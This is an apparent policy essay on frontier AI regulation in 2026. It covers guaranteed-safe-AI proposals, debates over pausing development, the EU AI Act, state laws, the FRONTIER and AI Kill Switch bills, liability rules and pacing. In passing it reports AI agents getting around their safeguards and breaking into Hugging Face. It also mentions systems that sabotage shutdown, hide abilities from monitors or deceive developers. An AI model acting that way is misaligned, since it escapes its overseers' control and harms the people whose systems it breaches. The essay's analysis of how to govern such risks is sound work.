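The comparison with machinery has an important limit, because an AI agent, unlike a saw, can search for ways around its safeguards. OpenAI's agents found ways around theirs before they broke into Hugging Face. A factory guard has to withstand wear and carelessness, but containment for an AI agent may have to withstand deliberate attacks by a system that is better at finding weaknesses than the people who built the containment.

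### Proof instead of testing

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, including Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, propose basing safety by design on mathematical guarantees. Such a guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within that world model.

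Suppose an AI system controls a power grid. The world model would describe how electricity flows and how equipment fails. The specification might require the chance of a major blackout in any year to stay below one in a million. The verifier would have to prove that the controller meets that limit under every condition the world model allows. Ordinary testing can't prove this because testers try only a sample of conditions.

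The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Suppose a proof shows that the probability of harm is at most one in a million if the model is accurate, and there is a one in a hundred chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The actual probability of harm is then at most the sum of the two, about 1%, and almost all of that comes from possible errors in the model, whose probability the proof does not establish. Engineers can compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a safe backup when the two diverge, but this helps only if the divergence appears before the harm does.

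The paper treats building accurate world models, writing usable specifications and verifying large neural networks as difficult research problems. Specifications are easiest to write for narrow jobs such as running a power grid. They are harder to write for a general assistant, which may answer questions about anything, because nobody has a mathematical definition of every harmful effect its answers could have.

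### Why supporters oppose limits on development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that the size of the risk from AI depends on people's choices and is not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards and how its developer tests them. The risk of losing control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well researchers can see what it is doing, and whether the developer holds it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, a law should regulate those choices. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wanted companies and governments to intervene "as surgically as possible".

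In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei asserts this view without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, leaving aside their economic and social effects. The two disagree about whether careful work can also make much more capable systems safe. Amodei believes it can, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. His opposition to a halt therefore rests on a factual judgement on which other experts disagree.

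Another argument is that researchers need capable models to study. The best-known version comes from the 2023 debate on pausing AI. In *AI pause will likely backfire (guest post)*, the researcher Nora Belrose argued that people make complex systems safe through a feedback loop, in which they observe a fault, choose a correction and check whether it worked. A pause would break this loop, she argued, because researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

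As evidence, Belrose pointed to the years before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Researchers then had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on, so they relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments, and she thought this work had achieved little. Developers made progress once they had large language models, for instance by training them on people's ratings of their answers. The comparison is imperfect because researchers during a pause would have GPT-4 to study, which nobody had before 2020.

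Belrose also shared the fear that faster chips would cause a sudden jump in capability after a pause. From 2006 to 2021, the computing power that a given sum buys doubled every 2.5 years. At that rate, it would grow 16-fold in ten years. A sudden jump would leave researchers without intermediate models to learn from. A pause that also limited chips, or ended gradually, would reduce the jump, though she doubted that governments would manage either.

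She was optimistic partly because researchers can read and change every number inside a neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Training can therefore correct a model more directly than a parent can correct a child. But researchers can read these numbers without understanding them. Olson (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* that, three years later, Amodei acknowledges researchers still understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models.

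The feedback argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Like Belrose, Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then. His reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), is that studying those models to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a "gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two spent studying them could greatly reduce the risk. So the premise that safety research needs capable models now gives him a reason to slow down. An opponent of any limit can still argue that future models will fail in new ways, which researchers can discover only by building them. That may be right, but the same argument would justify building each new model however little anyone understood the last one.

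Opponents of limits also stress the benefits that would be lost in a halt. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nobody can verify such a forecast in advance, but if it is even partly right, a long halt would lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

Limits could also concentrate power. Belrose thought that an effective worldwide pause would need an enforcement system that might become a permanent tyranny. A national limit would concentrate power less, but officials would still decide who may build the most valuable technology, and the companies already at the frontier might keep their lead. Safety requirements carry some of this risk too, because a large company can afford auditors more easily than a new one can. This is a reason to scale duties to a developer's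 size, as the FRONTIER Act would.

### AI as normal technology

The most developed case against drastic intervention is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and that it will probably transform society over decades. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't mean trivial.

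Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and the slower process of people and organisations adopting them. A better model has little effect until a company builds something with it and others reorganise their work around it. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, and longer ones where mistakes are dangerous.

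One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected sepsis. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious, which limits how fast anyone can put AI in charge of important decisions.

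Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that both the benefits and the risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, so policy should concentrate on deployment. This weakens a common objection to a pause. If benefits depend mostly on adoption, which is slow, pausing work on new frontier models for a year or two would delay those benefits less than Amodei's hopes for medicine suggest, because organisations would still be learning to use existing models. By the same reasoning, a pause would also prevent little harm, because the risks arise mainly from deployment too.

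The emphasis on deployment fits hospitals better than it fits AI companies. The Hugging Face break-in happened before any customer had the model, and AI developers adopt new models in their own research far faster than hospitals do. Attackers don't have to wait for slow adoption either. Kapoor and Narayanan concede this last point in their 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, where they say their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

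The follow-up describes three features that can make an intervention extraordinary. The first is that it restricts activity because of harm that people expect but haven't yet seen. The second is that it burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose tool a criminal might misuse. The third is that it bypasses normal government, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs. By this standard, a ban that Congress passed after open debate would be less extraordinary than the same ban by presidential order, though both would be precautionary.

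Kapoor and Narayanan are especially critical of nonproliferation, the attempt to keep dangerous capabilities out of most people's hands. Controls on nuclear weapons work to some degree because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that publicly available models trail the most advanced ones by months at most. A government that wanted to enforce nonproliferation would have to restrict open models, then access to commercial ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Even then, a single discovery that made training much cheaper could defeat the effort. They point out that the US government once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

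Kapoor and Narayanan's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a society to withstand harm and recover from it. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, installed patches faster, and paid people who reported flaws. Governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them. Kapoor and Narayanan propose using AI models to find weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker used AI.

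They admit that the transition to the internet was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down leading websites. They also admit that resilience needs money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, at which the American government has a poor record. Their approach avoids a single point of failure but depends on action by thousands of institutions.

Resilience is a more convincing answer to misuse than to loss of control. A hospital can repair its software after an attack, but it is less clear how a society would recover from a system that resisted correction. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to have prepared for that case, since they consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. According to Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), one of the four kinds of resilience measures in their essay explicitly assumes that humans stay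 in control. In slides on the essay, Narayanan describes preparation for catastrophic risks as "work to do but we're on track".

Readers can accept Narayanan and Kapoor's policy without accepting their premise that AI resembles earlier technologies. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that this premise does not follow from AI's effects being gradual. It still suggests that they may be right about policy, on the grounds that the United States must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

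### Binding rules or none

Opponents of development limits disagree about whether governments should require anything at all. Amodei wants strong requirements. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he proposed regulating frontier models much as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If they found an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Developers would also have to protect their weights from theft and promptly report serious incidents. By September he also wanted companies to slow down, so he no longer relies on safeguards alone.

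Others would regulate particular uses of AI. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, proposes requiring a person to authorise any use of lethal force and setting up direct lines between rival powers for AI-related crises. He thinks each country would benefit from these rules even if its rivals ignored them, which makes them easier to keep than a pause. Narayanan and Kapoor also favour regulating new high-stakes uses of AI and requiring transparency and auditing. Their case concerns catastrophic risk, and a review in Jotwell points out that it doesn't extend to laws on existing harms such as deepfakes.

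The Trump administration has opposed binding industry-wide rules, chiefly because it wants the United States to stay ahead of China. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump refused and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On this view, any rule that holds back American companies helps a competitor that doesn't have to follow it. The administration also presents AI as a source of growth. A January 2025 executive order made it US policy to maintain dominance in AI to promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security", and the administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, treated regulation as an obstacle to those goals.

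Trump also distrusts companies that ask for regulation. In a post in September 2026, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", and he called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax". Some technology executives and investors also say that warnings from the largest AI companies could lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposes an industry-wide slowdown, arguing that companies already have strong incentives to make their systems safe. He notes that Meta delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without asking rivals to do the same.

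It is reasonable to suspect the leading companies of self-interest, but their motives don't determine whether the danger is real. People with no stake in those companies, including many academics, give similar warnings. A legislature worried that safety requirements would favor large companies could exempt small developers and keep the leading ones from writing the tests. Zuckerberg's argument works best for failures that would drive away a company's customers, and is weaker for a catastrophe whose damage would far exceed what the company could pay.

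The argument about China is stronger against limits on development than against safety requirements. A cap on training would directly limit American capability. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* calls such a policy unilateral disarmament and says it would let other countries overtake American companies when the United States needs better tools against cyberattacks. Testing requirements add some expense and delay but don't limit capability. A requirement to protect model weights from theft could even serve the administration's purpose by making it harder for China to copy American models.

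In practice, the administration has intervened when it saw a specific danger. The Washington Free Beacon writes that in the summer of 2026 Trump moved from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of frontier models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. In June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models. According to the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Anthropic could comply only by disabling them for everyone, and it noted that rival systems could reproduce the vulnerability at issue. The administration has used official power over individual models while relying on voluntary promises, such as the September accord, for the industry as a whole. Companies can't plan for such decisions as they can for a published standard, and by Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria the decisions are more extraordinary than a testing law would be.

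### Requiring a safe design before anyone has one

Engineers know how saws injure people and how a guard prevents it, so a law can require a guard. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a frontier model might come to resist its developers. A regulator could accept the best existing practice, which may not be good enough, or insist on convincing evidence of safety, which might stop development. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told The Indian Express that regulation is not enough and called for an immediate and indefinite international moratorium.

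Supporters of safety requirements reply that the law can start with what people know and demand more as they learn. Amodei describes the difficulty as the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic thought detailed rules would probably miss the real dangers. It therefore supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents, so that legislators could later write better-targeted rules. By June 2026 he thought the evidence justified binding tests. He expects that the most powerful systems may eventually resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft, and that governments would then need stricter measures.

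Other industries have learned in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes, probably in part because of automated trading. Regulators responded with new curbs, including circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far.

The strategy of tightening requirements after harm occurs worked after the Flash Crash because markets survived and prices regained much of the loss the same day. It can also work for AI-assisted fraud, insecure code and many cyberattacks, where victims recover and investigators find the cause. It fails if the first serious harm is irreversible, as supporters of a halt fear, because the stricter requirements would come too late.

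It may also come too late for harms that people could survive. Amodei observes that Congress can take several years to act. In September 2026 he worried that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If both estimates are right, a legislature that waits for clear evidence will still be drafting its response when the damage occurs.

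Legislators could shorten the delay by letting a regulator raise standards without a new law. They could also decide in advance to slow or halt development once models cross set capability thresholds, as Anthropic has suggested. That would be a limit on development as well as a safety requirement.

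## What safety laws now oblige developers to do

The European Union and three American states have passed safety laws for frontier developers. These laws mostly oblige the largest companies to write down how they manage catastrophic risk, follow what they wrote, and report serious incidents. None of them requires a company to get official approval before training or releasing a frontier model, and only the EU's lets an authority take one off the market.

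### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can add others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will, so the notice may be due before training ends. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, but not its rules for these models.

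The developer must test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce large-scale risks from its development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out steps for meeting these duties. Companies that sign its safety chapter decide in advance what level of risk they will accept from weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. They send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, and usually let outside evaluators test it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties but must show in its own way that it meets them.

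The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers cover models on the EU market, so a company that used a model only for its own research and never offered it in Europe would largely fall outside them.

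### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They choose their own risk thresholds, but the law requires them to follow the framework they publish. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

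California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, without physical injury, would count only if it fell under a separate clause covering models that deceive their developers in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

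New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

Illinois went further than either state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent auditor to check their compliance every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that developers must send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the framework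 and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law firm considers the three state laws a de facto national standard because the companies they cover operate across the country.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Who checks | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market, presumed above 10^25 operations | The Commission's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
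| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | The state emergency office receives reports; the attorney general enforces | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same group | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same group | Independent auditors from 2028; the attorney general enforces | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

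A company with $20 billion in annual revenue faces a maximum penalty of $600 million in Europe, but only $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. It could treat the Illinois penalty as an ordinary expense, although a public finding that it broke its own safety promises might drive customers away.

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would reward outside review instead of requiring it. The state would license private bodies to certify developers, and a certified developer would have a defence if someone sued over an injury or property damage. How well this protects the public depends on the certifiers' standards, and developers that can choose among competing certifiers have a reason to pick a lenient one.

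### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would create a federal version of the state laws and add an emergency power. It would cover every developer that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers would have to publish a report when they release a model and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The bill counts any loss of control as an incident, whether or not it injures anyone.

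Large developers would also have to register with a new under secretary for AI security before developing or operating a frontier model. They would have to publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly audit, and usually report every three months on the risks from internal use. A developer would count as large if, over three years, it had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A research company that spent billions but had no revenue would therefore be exempt.

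The very largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent, government-licensed organisation to judge whether their framework and safeguards are good enough. The yearly audit checks only whether a company follows its own framework. If a framework promised tests for biological-weapons risk every six months, the auditor would check that the tests took place, and the licensed organisation would judge whether twice a year was often enough.

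Under the bill, safeguards are good enough if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill sets no fixed limit on that risk, so a model expected to bring great medical advances could pass with a higher chance of disaster than a less useful one. Someone must also estimate both the benefits and the risk, and developers have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

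The developer would choose and pay its assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to be lenient. To counter this, the government could revoke an assessor's licence if a model the assessor had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the assessor had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The threat of losing the licence would be the main deterrent, because people harmed by a model generally could not sue the assessor, except for death or serious physical injury caused by its willful misconduct.

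An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, in two stages:

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. It can request a hearing within ten days, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and bears the burden of justifying the order.
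2. A final order needs a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal needs a new finding based on current facts.

No court could review a provisional order until a final order followed, except on constitutional claims. The secretary could therefore stop a training run for six weeks before a judge considered the evidence. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years. By default, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not evade it by copying the model's abilities into a new one.

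The secretary can use this power to stop a wide range of activities, but only after finding a "present or impending" risk of the kind the states define. It is unclear whether a model that might escape control a year from now would qualify. The bill also lets the under secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model that needed less computing power would not be covered until Congress acted.

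The bill would also limit the government by making the emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June 2026, it did not have to follow any such procedure. Under the bill, a similar suspension based on an imminent catastrophic risk would need written reasons, an expiry date and notice to Congress.

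### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill backed by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system shut down after certain incidents. The department could act if a system sabotaged an instruction to shut it down, hid its abilities or actions from a monitor, or pursued a goal that nobody intended. It could also act if a system's unintended conduct killed at least ten people or caused $100 million in economic damage. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and the request would fail if the department did not answer within five days. Defying an order could cost the company $20 million a day.

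The bill's revenue test might exclude new models, because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, when a model released last month earned nothing. Whether it does depends largely on whether a court would treat a new model as part of an older product. The department could correct this, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It could not remove the exception for structured testing, because that is part of the definition of an incident. An order would also do little about a model whose weights the developer had published.

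### Prospects and preemption

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The elections improved both bills' prospects. Broadband Breakfast reported on 26 November that House Democrats had made Lieu their caucus chair, the party's fourth-highest post in the chamber, and that he wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the current Congress ends on 3 January. The bill was then still in the Homeland Security Committee. Wiblin sees signs that shutdown powers and mandatory incident reporting could attract veto-proof majorities. Otherwise, Congress could try to add them to a bill the president can hardly refuse to sign, such as the annual defence bill.

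Obernolte also hopes to pass AI legislation before January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The Russian newspaper describes a bill that would give a federal AI standards centre $100 million a year. The July summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions no such centre, so he may be referring to a broader package.

Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, as Lau, Frame and colleagues note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Her version would add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. It would also change the preemption of state law, the provision that most divides the bill's supporters.

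Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The July text would stop states from adopting or enforcing new substantive duties on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In their summary, the sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still apply general laws, protect children and regulate the people who use AI. Under Trahan's new version, federal law would override only weaker state laws. Lieu has also said he would reject a bill that prevented states from setting stricter standards than the federal ones.

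Preemption appeals to developers because they would otherwise have to follow different rules in every state. However, the July text's preemption clause has no delayed start, while developers would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks and arrange their first audits. If courts applied the clause to existing laws, as the sponsors intend, California's framework requirement could lapse months before the federal one began.

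State legislators also worry about losing the ability to act when Congress doesn't. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter opposing an earlier House draft that would have frozen state AI laws for three years. The federal government can discourage state laws even without preemption. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that a transparency bill passed a Utah House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed".

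### The White House Accord

The September accord between Trump and six technology executives resembles these laws in content. It provides for auditing and a board committee responsible for oversight. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. It sets no fine for a company that ignores it, and no authority can use it to inspect a model or halt a training run. Trump promised to name someone to oversee it, but that person would have no legal powers. A company that openly stopped complying would face no penalty, though one that lied to the public about its compliance might face a deception claim under consumer law.

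Voluntary testing in Britain is weak because developers can opt out. Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute before release, and the institute had no power to require it. The Mondaq commentary calls Anthropic's decision a first for a major model.

### Which measures reach training and internal use

| Measure | Training | Internal use | Release | Power to stop |
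|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the Commission; risk assessment includes development | Little, unless the model also reaches the EU market | Testing, safeguards and documentation | Can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| California, New York and Illinois | No approval needed | Frameworks cover it; developers report risks to the state | Public report | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Large developers must register first | Risk reports; outside assessment of the largest developers | Public report | Can suspend training, internal use or release |
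| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | None | Only systems also offered to outsiders | Operators must be able to shut systems down | Can order a shutdown after an incident outside testing |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | None |

The enacted laws place their strongest controls on the release of models. States now receive some information about internal use, which earlier rules mostly ignored, but they can only read the reports and punish a company for breaking its framework or failing to report. Only the FRONTIER Act and the Sanders and Casar bill would stop training. The FRONTIER Act would let an authority halt it, while the Sanders and Casar bill would impose a general pause without a finding about any particular model.

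The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that rules on release come too late for some dangers. A developer may discover only in testing that a model is dangerous, and by then someone can steal it or release it by accident. The weights of Meta's LLaMA model, for example, leaked online in 2023. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that, before a large training run, the developer submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, with evidence about the model's expected abilities, its security and the planned tests. Regulators might eventually have to approve each run, as they do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A second decision would follow before release. No enacted law requires the review before training, partly because nobody can reliably predict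 a model's abilities at that stage.

### What an injured person must prove

Someone harmed by an AI system usually can't sue under the new state laws. Illinois SB 315, for instance, has no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The victim has to rely on general liability law, which the FRONTIER Act would leave in place.

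Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and a patient dies because treatment is delayed. To win a negligence claim, the family must prove that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer, and that this carelessness caused the death. The carelessness may be the hardest to prove. If every company monitors its agents poorly, poor monitoring can look reasonable, although courts sometimes find a whole industry careless. An American court did so in 1932 because tugboat owners had not fitted their boats with radios that would have warned of a storm. A published safety framework can help the family, because a developer that ignored its own rules will struggle to argue that it acted reasonably.

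Negligence law encourages a developer to take the precautions a court would expect, but no more. A developer that took those precautions pays nothing, even if a patient died.

In a product-liability claim, a family suing over a death must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the death. They may not have to prove carelessness, though for a design defect they often have to point to a safer design. American courts have not settled whether software counts as a product, but a revised EU directive treats software, including AI, as one. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the directive, which also lets courts presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Developers have reason to keep up with their competitors on safety, because a safer design that a competitor has shown to be feasible can become evidence against them.

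Strict liability is the easiest standard for claimants to meet, because they must prove only the harm and its cause. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. A strictly liable developer would pay damages even if it had taken every known precaution, so it would have reason to find new precautions and to withhold a model if the remaining risk was too high. But because the developer bears the full cost of the harm and receives only part of the benefit to society, it might also withhold some models that would do more good than harm.

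### Why liability fails for the largest harms

Each of these rules depends on the defendant being able to pay. If a company worth $100 billion makes a model with a one in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $300 million on a safeguard that removed the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth much more than that to everyone else.

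Compensation also cannot undo some harms, such as deaths, and after a large enough catastrophe there may be no working court to order it. If an attacker combined advice from several models with public information, it would be hard to prove that one model made the difference. The developer could also argue that the legal cause was the attacker's crime rather than the model.

Compulsory insurance would help when a developer cannot pay the damages it owes. American law already requires the operators of nuclear power plants to carry insurance and to contribute to a shared fund if the damages from an accident exceed their coverage. An AI insurer would charge riskier developers more, giving them a reason to improve safety before anyone was harmed. If no insurer would cover a model, the requirement would in effect prohibit it. But insurers have little experience estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe,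 and they too can run out of money.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages after near misses, in which a system causes limited harm in a way that could have been catastrophic. The added damages would reflect the catastrophic harm, for which nobody could ever collect compensation. Suppose releasing a model creates a one in a million chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a one in 1,000 chance of a near miss. The expected catastrophic harm is $1 million. To make the developer bear that cost in advance, the court would award $1 billion after a near miss ($1 million divided by 1/1,000).

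The calculation depends on probabilities that a court would struggle to estimate. If the catastrophe had a one in 1,000 chance instead, the same formula would give $1 trillion, and the developer would again be unable to pay. The US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss caused $10 million in damage, a $1 billion punitive award would be 100 times the compensation. The proposal also helps only if a near miss comes before the catastrophe.

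Congress is considering narrower changes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents. WLRN, citing Politico, reported that drafts of a revised Senate bill by John Thune and Amy Klobuchar would make AI companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms.

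### Why many people want both

The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that regulation and liability have different weaknesses, so society often needs both. Liability works well when companies know more than officials about how to reduce a risk, because it lets them choose the method. Regulation works better when a company couldn't pay for the harm or might escape a lawsuit. Both conditions apply to frontier AI, since developers know their models far better than any agency does but could cause more damage than they can pay for. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, took a similar position in November 2026. According to Lau and colleagues, its roadmap calls for mandatory incident reporting, government power to halt the release of catastrophically risky models, and AI liability rules.

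Combining regulation with liability works only if companies that comply with regulation can still be held liable. If certification gave complete protection from lawsuits, a developer that discovered a danger its certifier had missed would lose much of its financial reason to fix it. But developers would have less reason to seek certification if courts gave compliance no weight. A legislature could treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care that a claimant can rebut, for instance by showing that the developer knew of the danger and did not disclose it.

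## The case for slowing development until safeguards catch up

Current safety laws govern how developers test, document and release a model, but not when they can start on the next one. Supporters of pacing want to control that timing too. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Development would continue, but there would be more time for safety work between one level and the next.

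### The employees' letter

Pacing became a prominent demand in July 2026, when 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI companies might soon automate their own research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. Competition kept each company and each country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the ability to slow down later and were not yet asking anyone to do so.

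Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that some of the signatories agreed on little. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

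According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who also signed, said that most signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "much faster than even today's". These signatories expect automation to greatly speed up research.

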